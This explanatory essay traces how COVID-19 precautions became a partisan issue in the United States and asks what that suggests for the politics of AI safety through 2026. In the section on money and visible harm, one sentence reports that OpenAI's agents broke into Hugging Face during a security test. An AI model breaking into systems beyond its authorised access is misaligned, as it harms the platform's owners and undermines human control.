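# COVID-19's partisan split as a warning for the politics of AI safety

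## How Americans divided by party over masks, lockdowns and vaccines

COVID-19 reached the United States in early 2020 and had killed about 1.1 million Americans by May 2023. Within weeks of its arrival, Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they worried about the virus and what they did about it. Over the next two years, the split spread from social distancing to masks and then vaccines. From 2023, some people writing on AI policy took this history as a warning that AI safety (work and policy to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including misuse and loss of human control) could also become one party's cause. More writers compare AI safety to climate change. The value of the COVID comparison depends first on what happened in the pandemic and how well researchers measured it.

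A partisan gap is the difference, in percentage points, between Democrats and Republicans on a survey answer or a measured behaviour. If 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans wear masks, the gap is 20 points. Polarization is the movement of the two parties' supporters towards opposite positions, so a gap that has always existed is not evidence of it. Politicization means that an issue has become a matter of open political dispute, whether or not the dispute follows party lines. An elite cue is a signal from a politician, party or prominent commentator about what position supporters should take. Elite cues matter because most people give politics little attention and need some shortcut to an opinion.

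### Distancing and lockdowns

The official response began with broad agreement. Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, was among the first to order a whole state's schools to close, on 12 March 2020. A week later Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, issued the first statewide stay-at-home order. Americans came to call such orders, along with school and business closures, lockdowns. On 25 March the Senate passed the CARES Act, a relief law worth about $2 trillion, by 96 votes to none.

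The public had already begun to divide. For *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes*, Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky (2021) surveyed 3,000 adults between 20 and 23 March, days before that vote. They asked about 38 behaviours, worries and policy preferences, then compared Democrats with Republicans of similar age, sex, race, income, education and marital status in the same state and the same kind of place, urban or rural. Most people said they were taking precautions, with 85% washing their hands more often and 77% avoiding gatherings. But Democrats were 19 points more likely than Republicans to look for information about the disease, 17 points more likely to avoid contact with others, 12 points more likely to avoid gatherings and 9 points more likely to wash their hands more often.

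These gaps were nearly always larger than those between college and high-school graduates, or between people with incomes of $150,000 and $50,000 a year. The three political scientists also ran a procedure that keeps only the most useful predictors of each answer. It selected being a Democrat as a predictor for 31 of the 38 items, and the next most useful predictor, having only a high-school education, for 17. The gaps remained when they adjusted for right-wing news sources, local case counts or local restrictions.

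Republicans and Democrats did not differ that week on help for firms, limits to domestic travel or letting state governments lead, and Republicans were keener than Democrats on closing the country to international travel. Gadarian and colleagues acknowledge that people in the survey described their own behaviour, and that Democrats may have exaggerated their caution to signal which side they were on. They also acknowledge that the survey shows a correlation between party and behaviour, but not that party caused the behaviour. They doubt that Republicans are simply less anxious about disease by temperament, because in 2014, under a Democratic president, Republicans were more worried than Democrats about Ebola.

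Phone records measure physical distancing without relying on self-reports. The psychologist Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues used daily location data from about 15 million smartphones in 3,025 counties to compare movement between 9 March and 29 May 2020 with movement before 9 March. *Partisan differences in physical distancing are linked to health outcomes*, a Johns Hopkins review of their paper, reports that general movement and visits to non-essential services fell by 24% on average in counties that had voted for Donald Trump in 2016 and by 38% in counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for race, age, income, case numbers, state policy and other factors.

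The partisan gap in distancing widened as the pandemic got worse, though Gollwitzer's team had expected it to close, Axios reported in *Partisanship is a public health threat* (2020). Stay-at-home orders widened the gap further because they reduced movement more in Democratic counties. Counties that distanced less had faster growth in infections 17 to 23 days later, and in deaths 25 to 31 days later. Those delays are about what one would expect if distancing reduced infections and deaths.

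The weakness is that the data describe counties rather than individual voters. People in a Trump-leaning county may travel more because shops are further apart or because fewer jobs can be done from home. The team adjusted for some of this with fairly crude measures, and Gollwitzer told PsyPost, "Our work was not causal." Still, together with the March survey, the phone data make it hard to argue that the parties differed only in what they said. *A tale of two pandemics* (Fan, Orhun and Turjeman, 2023) combined phone locations with 13,334 survey responses from April 2020 to February 2021 and found that the gap did not narrow, even among people at heightened risk of dying.

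### Masks

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, did not recommend masks to the general public until April 2020. In May the parties still differed only in degree. HuffPost reported a poll that month in which majorities of both parties favoured masks, and 62% of Americans called the decision to wear one a matter of public health more than personal choice. By late June, Axios's *The U.S. divide on coronavirus masks* (2020) described a "clear and growing political divide" across months of its polling with Ipsos.

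The partisan gap in mask-wearing then narrowed, contrary to the usual picture of two camps drifting further apart. In Pew Research Center polling reported by TechNewsLit (2020), 65% of Americans, but only 53% of Republicans, wore masks in stores in June 2020. By November the national figure was 87% and the partisan gap had shrunk. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found a similar rise using a stricter question. The share who wore a mask every time they left home rose from 52% in May to 73% in December, with gains in every partisan group, according to Cancer Health.

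The parties still disagreed about masks even as their behaviour converged. In the same December poll, nearly half of Republicans still saw masks as mainly a personal choice. When Pew Research Center asked people in late summer to describe in their own words how the outbreak had made life difficult, no topic divided the parties more than masks. In Pew polling that The Washington Times (2020) covered in December, 87% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans were bothered by people who went without masks in public, a gap of 32 points. In the same poll, the parties were 3 points apart on whether the virus was a major threat to the economy.

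### Vaccines

Republicans were less likely than Democrats to get vaccinated, although vaccines ought to have been the easiest measure for them to accept. Trump's administration launched Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme that paid to speed up the development and manufacture of COVID vaccines, in May 2020, and regulators authorised the first two that December, while Trump was still president. Republicans' reluctance began before Joe Biden took office. KFF (2021) notes that in September 2020 a majority of Republicans already said they would not get vaccinated, while Democrats were more evenly split.

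The partisan gap in actual vaccinations opened in the spring of 2021, as supply caught up with demand. KFF tracked it by comparing counties that Trump and Biden had won in 2020. Truthout reported the earlier figures, and *The Red/Blue Divide in COVID-19 Vaccination Rates* (Kates, Tolbert and Orgera, 2021) presented those for September.

| 2021 | Vaccination rate, Trump counties | Vaccination rate, Biden counties | Gap (points) |
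|---|---|---|---|
| April | 20.6% | 22.8% | 2.2 |
| May | 28.5% | 35.0% | 6.5 |
| 6 July | 35.0% | 46.7% | 11.7 |
| 13 September | 39.9% | 52.8% | 12.9 |

KFF's surveys of individuals show more clearly who was getting vaccinated. In April 2021, 43% of adults had not had a dose; of these, 42% were Republicans or leaned Republican and 36% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. By October, only 27% of adults had not had a dose, and those shares were 60% and 17%. As a share of all adults, unvaccinated Republicans fell from about 18% to about 16%, while unvaccinated Democrats fell from about 15% to under 5%. These are rough figures from separate samples, but they show that many Democrats without a dose in April were waiting for one, while most Republicans without a dose were not.

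Party had by then become a stronger predictor of vaccination than age, race, education or insurance. Still, 59% of Republicans had taken at least one dose. As with masks, people who complied could still disagree about the measure. Among the vaccinated, 73% of Republicans called vaccination a personal choice, while 81% of Democrats called it everyone's responsibility.

### Deaths before and after the vaccines

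Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, asked whether the partisan gap extended to deaths. They measured excess deaths, which are the number of people who died minus the number expected to die without a pandemic. This measure doesn't require judging whether COVID caused a particular death, which is useful when testing is patchy or death certificates are unreliable, but it does require a good estimate of expected deaths.

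Wallace and colleagues matched 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to the two states' 2017 voter files. They fitted a statistical model to weekly deaths in 2018 and 2019, separately by county, party and age group, and projected it forward. If the model predicts 100 deaths in a group in a given week and 120 people die, the excess death rate is 20%. Each party has its own baseline, so the comparison accounts for the possibility that one party's voters may have been older or sicker to begin with, as long as that difference would otherwise have stayed steady.

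From March 2020 to March 2021, before all adults could get a vaccine, the excess death rate was 19.4% for Republicans and 18.8% for Democrats. After adjustment for age and state, the Republican rate was 0.9 percentage points lower, but the uncertainty range included zero. From April to December 2021, the rates were 25.8% for Republicans and 18.1% for Democrats. The adjusted Republican rate was 7.7 points higher, with an uncertainty range of 6.0 to 9.3, which makes it about 43% higher than the Democratic rate. Nearly all of the change came from the rise in the Republican rate.

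The timing of the gap in deaths between Republicans and Democrats is the best evidence that vaccination contributed to it. If Republicans had been dying more because of poorer health or thinner insurance, the gap would probably have appeared in the first year too, but there was none then. The gap was also largest in counties with low vaccination rates and close to zero in those with the highest.

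But Wallace and colleagues did not know who had been vaccinated or what anyone died of. Party could be a proxy for some other risk that only began to matter in mid-2021, such as one that made the Delta variant more dangerous. The overall gap also came mainly from Ohio, and Florida had no statistically significant gap over the whole period. Among people aged 65 to 74, Democrats had the higher excess death rate. Results from two states may not hold for the whole country, and the mortality records covered only about 83.5% of deaths nationally.

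The earlier studies found that Republicans distanced less in 2020, yet they did not die at a higher rate in the pandemic's first year. The gap in behaviour may have been too small to affect death rates or, in the case of masks, may have closed too soon. Distancing may also protect neighbours of both parties about equally, so that carelessness harms a whole county, while a vaccine mostly protects the person who takes it. The data do not settle which explanation is right, but they suggest caution about inferring a difference in deaths from a partisan gap in surveys.

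### After the emergency

By the time the federal government ended the public health emergency in May 2023, the division had spread to vaccines unrelated to COVID. In 2016, 83% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans thought healthy children should have to get the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine to attend public school. Republican support was still 79% in 2019 but fell to 57% in 2023 and 52% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *How Do Americans View Childhood Vaccines, Vaccine Research and Policy?* (2025). Democratic support rose slightly to 86%, The 19th (2025) reported. The gap between the parties grew from 4 points to 34, almost entirely because Republican support fell.

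Republicans object much more to the requirement than to the vaccine. In the same 2025 survey, 78% of Republicans said the MMR vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks, though that was down from 91% in 2016. In a January 2026 poll by KFF (2026), the gap between the parties varied with the vaccine's history. At least eight in ten people in each party were confident that the MMR and polio vaccines are safe for children. For the hepatitis B vaccine, the figures were 85% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans. For the COVID vaccine, they were 79% and 28%, a gap of 51 points five years after the first doses.

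More recent evidence is mixed. In October, KFF (2026) again reported high confidence across parties in many long-standing childhood vaccines, shortly after Trump signed an executive order calling for the MMR shot to be split into three. Gallup's *Perceived Importance of Childhood Vaccines Edges Up* (Brenan, 2026) reported in November that over seven in ten Americans support childhood vaccination, though attitudes were less favourable than in earlier decades, particularly among Republicans. KFF's *Midterm Election Update* (2026) describes falling childhood vaccination rates, more exemptions from school requirements and a major resurgence of measles.

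Trust in the CDC fell first among Republicans and then among Democrats. CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes* quotes KFF's president, Drew Altman, as saying that 90% of Republicans trusted the agency six years before the January 2026 poll. By January 2026, only 43% trusted it for reliable information on vaccines. Democrats' trust held up until Trump returned to office and his appointees began to change vaccine policy. It fell from 88% in September 2023 to 55% in January 2026.

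Pollsters disagree about which party now trusts the CDC more. KFF still has Democrats ahead by 12 points. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026) asked that spring about trust in the CDC's health recommendations in general. Democrats' trust had dropped from 92% to 34% in a year, while Republicans' had risen slightly, from 63% to 67%. The difference in wording may explain some of the contradiction, but hardly all of it. In both polls, Democrats had trusted the CDC throughout the pandemic but quickly lost confidence in it once Republicans were running it.

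## What turned a shared threat into a party issue

National emergencies often unite people behind their leaders for a while, but Gadarian and colleagues point out that COVID did not, since the parties had already divided by late March 2020. Researchers and critics have blamed politicians' messages, the beliefs that liberals and conservatives already held, the uneven spread of the disease and its harms, and the conduct of public health experts. Several of these explanations could be true at once. Timing helps to separate them, because events after March 2020 may have widened the split but cannot have started it.

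There is less evidence than the volume of writing suggests. *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a 2025 systematic review, found only nine eligible studies, four of them from the United States. All nine were cross-sectional, comparing people or places at one point in time, so they cannot show what caused what.

### Cues from politicians

If elite cues caused the split, politicians should have diverged before voters did, and some evidence suggests they did. *Elusive consensus* (Green et al., 2020) studied tweets about the pandemic by members of Congress. It measured polarization by how reliably a computer could guess the author's party from a tweet's words and date. By this measure, polarization peaked in mid-February, about a month before the survey by Gadarian and colleagues. Democrats tweeted about the crisis more often and stressed threats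 to health and workers, while Republicans focused more on China and business.

The order of events fits, but few voters read their representatives' tweets, and both groups may have been reacting to something else, such as President Trump's early statements playing down the danger. Vaccine intentions are better evidence because they changed so much. In Anchorage Daily News' *How political leaders could persuade more Americans to get a COVID-19 vaccination* (2020), a researcher describes five national surveys, conducted between April and December 2020 with a total of 4,998 people. Partisans' willingness to be vaccinated shifted as leading Republicans and Democrats disagreed about vaccines. Deep values don't usually change over a few months, so the swings suggest people were responding to the news.

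Party also had a growing effect on people's willingness to stay at home, especially among Republicans, according to *Partisan Pandemic* (2020), which drew on about 1.1 million survey responses from April to September 2020. Partisanship explained that willingness better than people's health concerns did. *Understanding American Public Support for COVID-19 Risk Mitigation* found that Republicans who liked Trump more were less supportive of protective measures than other Republicans, while Democrats who liked Biden more were more supportive than other Democrats. That fits the cue explanation, but keen Trump supporters may also have disliked government restrictions more to begin with.

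State governors began recommending that people stay at home on different dates, which allows a more direct test. *Political partisanship influences behavioral responses to governors' recommendations for COVID-19 prevention* (Grossman, Kim and colleagues, 2020) used governors' tweets to date these recommendations and phone locations to track movement in 3,100 counties during March 2020. The recommendations reduced movement about as much as the later legal orders did, and they had a larger effect in Democratic-leaning counties than in Republican-leaning ones.

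Grossman and colleagues found that the difference between Democratic and Republican counties was larger under Republican governors, and that Democratic counties responded more to Republican governors than to Democratic ones. This is not what we would expect if people simply followed their own side. One explanation is that a Republican who urged caution was a surprising validator, meaning someone who endorses a position their own side isn't expected to hold. Democrats may have concluded that the threat must be serious if even a Republican governor said so. Republicans may have given more weight to Trump than to their governor, or may have had other reasons to keep moving about. County data can't show which of these explanations is right.

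### What liberals and conservatives already believed

Politicians may also have told their supporters what those supporters were already inclined to think. This is hard to test with surveys, because politicians have usually taken positions on a new issue by the time pollsters ask about it. *In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) avoids this problem by using GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained on text published up to October 2019. The model had learned how liberals and conservatives wrote about politics, but its training text contained nothing about COVID.

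The three sociologists began each prompt by describing a speaker as either a strong conservative, lifelong Republican and Trump voter, or a strong liberal, lifelong Democrat and Clinton voter. They then wrote that the COVID-19 pandemic had become a big political issue, named a controversy such as mask mandates, and left the model to complete the speaker's opinion. They covered 49 issues in 179 wordings and ran each wording 500 times for each kind of speaker, which produced 179,000 answers. Software scored whether each answer was closer in meaning to, for example, "good idea" or "bad idea".

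A forecast counted as correct if the simulated liberals and conservatives differed in the same direction as real ones did in later surveys. The model was right in 84% of cases, compared with about half for guessing. In a separate check on older issues, such as abortion and gun control, most wordings gave the right direction for 35 of 37 questions.

The result is hard to explain by leaders' cues alone. If liberals and conservatives had no leanings on masks or lockdowns until politicians supplied them, a model with none of those politicians' statements in its training data should have done no better than chance. When Kozlowski and colleagues had the model justify its answers, the simulated liberals tended to cite safety and trust in science and government, while the simulated conservatives tended to cite personal freedom and distrust of government.

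Still, the direction of the split was not obvious in advance. Psychologists had linked conservatism to fear of threats and contamination, which might have made conservatives the more cautious side, and some liberals had long been suspicious of vaccines and drug companies. The model mistakenly simulated conservatives as more likely than liberals to call the virus dangerous, often because they described it as a foreign weapon, and as more willing to require proof of vaccination on planes and in restaurants. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that conservatives could have embraced caution if leaders had presented the virus as a foreign threat to national security.

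The method has serious limits. Simulated answers are not people's opinions, and the prompts described committed partisans and called each issue controversial, which may have encouraged stereotyped replies. The 84% counts only whether the direction was right, so a 2-point gap and a 50-point gap count equally. The training text also contained decades of politicians' arguments about mandates and regulation. The study therefore shows that most disagreements did not need new cues in 2020 to set their direction, but it does not show that cues never mattered.

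The simulation also fits badly with one real measurement. Its conservatives were more likely to accuse the CDC of exaggerating the danger, but the great majority of real Republicans still trusted the agency when the pandemic began. General suspicion of government already existed, but only the pandemic turned it against the CDC. Existing beliefs probably made it much easier for the parties to split in one direction than the other, while politicians and events affected how far apart they moved.

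### Who fell ill and who bore the costs

The worst outbreaks in the spring of 2020 were in and around cities such as New York, Detroit and New Orleans, where most voters are Democrats. Many people in rural, Republican areas lived under restrictions for weeks before they knew anyone who was ill. Closures also cost some people more than others. Office workers could often keep their salaries and work from home, while waiters and shop owners could lose their incomes. A person who sees little disease and loses income because of precautions has reason to doubt them, whatever politicians say.

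If this were the main cause, partisans with similar experiences should have agreed. Some evidence suggests that they did. *Personal hardship narrows the partisan gap in COVID-19 and climate change responses*, by Constantino, Cooperman and colleagues, used three national survey waves from 2020. It found that the partisan gap in concern, policy support and intended behaviour was smaller among people who had suffered more from the pandemic, and sometimes disappeared at high levels of hardship. In Northeastern University's *Is COVID-19 Becoming Less Polarizing?*, one of the researchers explained that hardship included effects on a person's job or health and on the health of friends and family.

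But Constantino and colleagues compared different people instead of following the same people before and after a loss. Republicans who were already worried may have been more likely to describe what happened to them as hardship. Other studies find that experience mattered less. *Political Identity Over Personal Impact* used Pew data on 6,383 adults and found that party predicted distress, perceived threat and support for restrictions better than losing a job or income did, according to a summary in *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. *Morbid Polarization*, which used differences in the timing of outbreaks across states, found that the parties' policy preferences diverged early and that personal experience had little to do with it.

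These results conflict less than they seem to, because severe hardship may change minds even if party predicts opinion better across the whole population, most of whom have not suffered severely. But uneven exposure can't explain the start of the split, because the gaps in the March survey remained after adjustment for local case counts. The gap in distancing also didn't close as the virus spread into Republican areas later in 2020. The gap in mask-wearing did narrow that autumn, perhaps partly because of worse local outbreaks, but mask mandates and shop rules are equally plausible explanations.

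### How experts behaved

Some critics put much of the blame on public health experts, who, they say, gave Republicans reasons to distrust them. Their first example is usually masks. In late February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told the public to stop buying masks, saying that they did not protect ordinary people but that health workers needed them. In early April the CDC recommended face coverings for everyone. Officials cited new evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus, but the earlier message had mixed a claim about whether masks worked with a worry about supply. People who noticed this could reasonably wonder whether officials would be less than candid again.

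In June more than 1,200 health professionals signed an open letter in support of the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. They argued that racism was itself a threat to public health and advised protesters to wear masks and keep their distance. They also said they did not support protests against stay-at-home orders. To many conservatives, who had been told to miss funerals and church services, this looked like a political judgement presented as a medical one.

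School closures did longer-lasting damage, because children missed months of teaching. In the summer of 2020 Trump demanded that schools reopen, and support for reopening became associated with him. Schools in Democratic areas tended to stay remote longer. An opinion essay in Tablet argues that the association with Trump silenced scientists who had doubts about closures. It cites editorials in leading medical journals about a "climate of fear" and claims that some scientists fitted their public statements to a partisan story. The essay is partisan, and fear among scientists is hard to measure. There is firmer evidence that medical training does not protect people from political bias. *The political polarization of COVID-19 treatments among physicians and laypeople* (Levin, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) found that ideology predicted beliefs about COVID treatments among both critical care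 doctors and the public. The division was associated with a preference for partisan cable news, but not with exposure to scientific research.

*In Covid's Wake* (2025), by the Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee, is the fullest case against experts. They argue that pandemic planners before 2020 had doubted that prolonged closures would work and had warned of the harm they would cause, but that officials set this advice aside with little debate. In their view, experts then treated value judgments, such as how to weigh children's schooling against older people's safety, as if science could settle them, and dismissed critics as dangerous or ignorant. Macedo and Lee also report that states with stricter measures did not have clearly lower COVID death rates before vaccines arrived.

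Public health critics of the book reply that comparing states is a poor way to judge the measures. Nearly every state closed much of its economy in the spring of 2020, many people stayed at home before any order, and outbreaks struck at different times. They also say that Macedo and Lee use hindsight to judge decisions that officials made while hospitals were filling up. Dissenters also had some access to government. In October 2020, Trump's health secretary met the scientists who wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, a statement against lockdowns released that month. These replies weaken the claim that closures achieved little, but they do less to answer the complaint about how experts argued, because officials can lose trust by hiding a policy's harms even when they are right about the policy.

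Experts' conduct came too late to explain the split, though, because the parties had divided before the change of advice on masks, the June letter or the long school closures. Experts also kept much of their influence afterwards. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) found that in October 2020, people were 5.5 points more likely to say they would take a vaccine when a survey described it as endorsed by Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, with no clear difference by party. Experts' mistakes more plausibly deepened Republican distrust and gave hostile politicians something to use.

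### Could leaders have avoided the split?

Canada is the usual example of political parties agreeing about COVID-19. In *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus*, Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues (2020) studied politicians' social media posts, internet searches and public opinion in the first weeks of the pandemic. They found that Canadian politicians of all parties agreed that the virus was serious and that people should keep their distance, and so did the public. They explain this by arguing that opinion on a prominent issue tends to polarize unless political leaders agree.

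The Canadian consensus only partly lasted. *Regional and Temporal Patterns of Partisan Polarization during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Yang, Imouza et al., 2024) cites research in which Liberal supporters followed COVID guidelines more than supporters of the Conservatives or the populist People's Party did. The paper also analyses over 50 million tweets from Canada and the United States between October 2020 and January 2021 to measure how differently left- and right-leaning users wrote about lockdowns, masks and vaccines. Differences tended to be larger in conservative regions of both countries, although Canada has too few provinces for a reliable pattern. The comparison suggests that leaders can delay and soften a split. Because Canada also differs from the United States in its party system, its health service and much else, the comparison does not suggest that American leaders could have prevented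 one.

Experiments can isolate the effect of who proposes a policy, because researchers can change the proposer and keep everything else the same. *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States in August 2020. Each person read one of two plans for managing the pandemic, randomly attributed to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or experts, and rated it from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support).

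Average support for the plan was 1.00 when it came from a person's own side, 0.66 when it came from the other side, 0.99 when it came from experts, and 0.93 when it came from the bipartisan coalition. So partisans supported a bipartisan plan almost as much as one from their own side. The effect of politicians' cues was not significantly larger in the United States than the average across countries, and in the United Kingdom it was close to zero.

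A third of a point on a seven-point scale is a small effect. The effect was much larger when Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,463 of the same Americans again around the November 2020 election, this time about sharing vaccines with other countries. Democrats' support averaged 1.13 for a plan from Biden and Democratic policymakers but −0.15 for one from Trump and Republican policymakers. Republicans' support averaged 1.36 for their own side's plan and −0.05 for the Democrats'. Plans from experts or a bipartisan coalition again did better overall than plans from one party. However, each participant saw only one endorsement, with no rival politician or television host attacking it. Flores and colleagues warn that experts lose this advantage if the public comes to see them as partisan.

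Vaccine endorsements are a harder test, because by 2021 many Republicans had already made up their minds. *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans* (Pink et al., 2021) tested endorsements on 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans. Those who saw Republican politicians endorse vaccination reported intentions 7.0% higher than those who saw Democrats endorse it, and 5.7% higher than a control group. The Democratic endorsement also made people less willing to encourage others to get vaccinated. *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters* (Robertson, Bentele et al., 2021) found a larger effect among 387 unvaccinated Trump voters. Those who watched Trump recommend the vaccine were 85% more likely than a control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they intended to get it.

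Other results are less encouraging. *Assessing the effectiveness of COVID-19 vaccine lotteries* cites earlier work in which endorsements by Trump and the World Health Organization did not change Republicans' intentions. Baxter-King and colleagues ran the largest set of tests, ten experiments with 85,191 respondents between 2020 and 2022. The table gives some of their results. The mask results measure agreement with the CDC's current advice, and the others measure willingness to get a vaccine or booster.

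| Message | Date | Average change (points) | Did the effect differ by party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump endorses a vaccine | October 2020 | −9.2 | Yes: negative for Democrats, positive for strong Republicans |
| Fauci endorses a vaccine | October 2020 | +5.5 | Not clearly |
| Biden endorses the vaccine (unvaccinated people only) | March–April 2021 | −9.7 | Not clearly |
| CDC says vaccinated people can go without masks | June 2021 | +6.0 | No |
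| CDC says everyone should wear masks indoors | September 2021 | +1.5 | No |
| Facts about a winter surge and boosters (vaccinated people without a booster) | October 2022 | More than +8 | No |

Trump's endorsement helped with strong Republicans, as Pink and colleagues' work would suggest, but it put off so many Democrats that it did more harm than good overall. When the survey named Trump and Fauci together, the harm disappeared. Facts and official guidance raised support by similar amounts among Republicans and Democrats, who started from different levels, so the gap remained. All these experiments measured what people said they would do, and some asked them to imagine a conversation with a doctor. Outside experiments, cues also lose their effect over time. When Trump recommended the vaccines at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, some of his supporters booed.

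The evidence suggests that American leaders could have narrowed the partisan split but probably not eliminated it. Early agreement between Trump and leading Democrats would have removed the strongest signal that caution was one party's position. Mandates would still have clashed with many conservatives' views about government, and closures would have harmed some people far more than others.

### What advocates could change

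Public health advocates could influence only some of these causes. They could not choose where the virus struck first, undo decades of conservative suspicion of government, or decide what a president said on television, but they had some influence over other politicians. They could brief Republicans early, ask them to speak first, and let them share the credit, although the governors' results suggest that this would have persuaded Democrats more easily than Republicans.

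Advocates had more say over the policies. An adviser who recommends closing restaurants can also recommend paying the staff and say when the closure should end. Advocates had the most control over their own conduct. They could have admitted that masks were scarce, applied the same standard to every large gathering, and acknowledged that closing schools caused harm as well as preventing it. This could not have prevented a division that began in March 2020, but it would have given Republicans fewer reasons to distrust later advice.

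## The warning about AI, and how AI politics has developed since 2023

In the spring of 2023, neither party had a settled position on AI. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had only recently brought AI to wide public attention. Jacob Stern described the situation that April in an Atlantic article, *Somehow, AI Isn't Partisan Yet*, which Low (2023) reposted as *Why Public Disputes About AI Have Been Mostly Non-Partisan. So Far*. Lilliana Mason, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins who studies polarization, told Stern that issues become politicized mainly because of what leaders say about them. Stern gave the example of COVID, which was not a political issue until Republican rhetoric playing down the virus helped open a partisan gap.

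Stern named three developments that could do the same to AI. Joe Biden, Donald Trump or famous television hosts might take sides. AI might start to hurt large numbers of people, for example by taking their jobs. Or the industry might give large sums to one party to defeat bipartisan regulation, as Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, feared. Stern did not guess which side each party would take, and gave reasons why either might oppose AI.

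A blunter version of the warning circulated in online discussions of AI safety in 2025. According to this version, AI safety was in the same position as pandemic safety just before COVID-19. It predicted that professionals and students, whose jobs AI threatens, would pull the left towards regulation, while business owners and manual workers, who stand to gain from cheaper services, would make the right pro-AI.

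Some writers mention COVID only in passing. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, cite climate change and the pandemic to show how division can undermine a collective response, but their paper is about a dispute among researchers over present and future harms. The sociologist Jason Jones (2026), in *Support for AI Development*, warns that AI could become politicized and makes the more common comparison, with climate change.

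### Leaders take sides

Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, and Trump repealed it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

By then the word "safety" had also become politically charged. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) describes how, after ChatGPT's release, the term came to cover efforts to stop chatbots from repeating falsehoods, including those about COVID vaccines. Those efforts sounded like censorship to many conservatives.

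Trump's second administration turned to preemption, using federal measures to override or block state AI laws. In 2025 it supported a ten-year moratorium on such laws. When that failed in the Senate, Trump ordered the Justice Department in December to challenge state AI laws in court. In an essay summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier wrote that Republicans were following Trump in doubting any regulation of the industry, while Democrats stressed consumer protection and the concentration of corporate power.

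The dispute came closer to AI safety itself in September 2026, when leaders of the main AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Trump objected that China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The new interest in reform had followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's chief adviser on AI, went further than Trump and suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", as Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

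By the start of December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote in the conservative National Review that the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

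This looks a good deal like 2020, with the president playing down a danger and an ally questioning the motives of those who raise it. But in June 2026 Trump also signed an order for a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Sacks has told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, than have the government approve models. A Republican who listens to Sacks could conclude that AI is dangerous and still oppose Amodei's plan.

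### Money and visible harm

Beyer's fear about money has only partly come true. The industry's largest political group is Leading the Future, a super PAC, meaning a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes state-by-state regulation and has separate arms for backing Democrats and Republicans. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a Democratic state legislator who sponsored New York's AI safety bill.

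The other side organised in much the same way. Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to support candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. So in congressional races the rival groups disagreed over regulation, but each courted both parties. One large exception was the $25 million that Brockman and his wife gave to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. That donation is closer to what Beyer had in mind.

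The clearest cases of harm from AI before 2026 involved chatbots and vulnerable users, and they brought the parties together. After reports of suicides and delusions linked to chatbots, the Federal Trade Commission, under Trump's appointees, opened an inquiry into AI companions, and Senate Republicans began investigating AI companies over child safety, according to Tech Brew (2025).

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. That incident and others like it raised the question of human control far more directly. Politicians then split over whether to slow down, but voters in both parties still wanted AI kept under control. But Mason's warning was conditional on AI hurting large numbers of people, which these incidents did not do. Mass job losses would be a much harder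 test of that agreement between voters, particularly if they fell more heavily on one party's voters.

### What voters think

Democrats and Republicans agree most about the danger. In the late September 2026 AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll from the same month, in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity.

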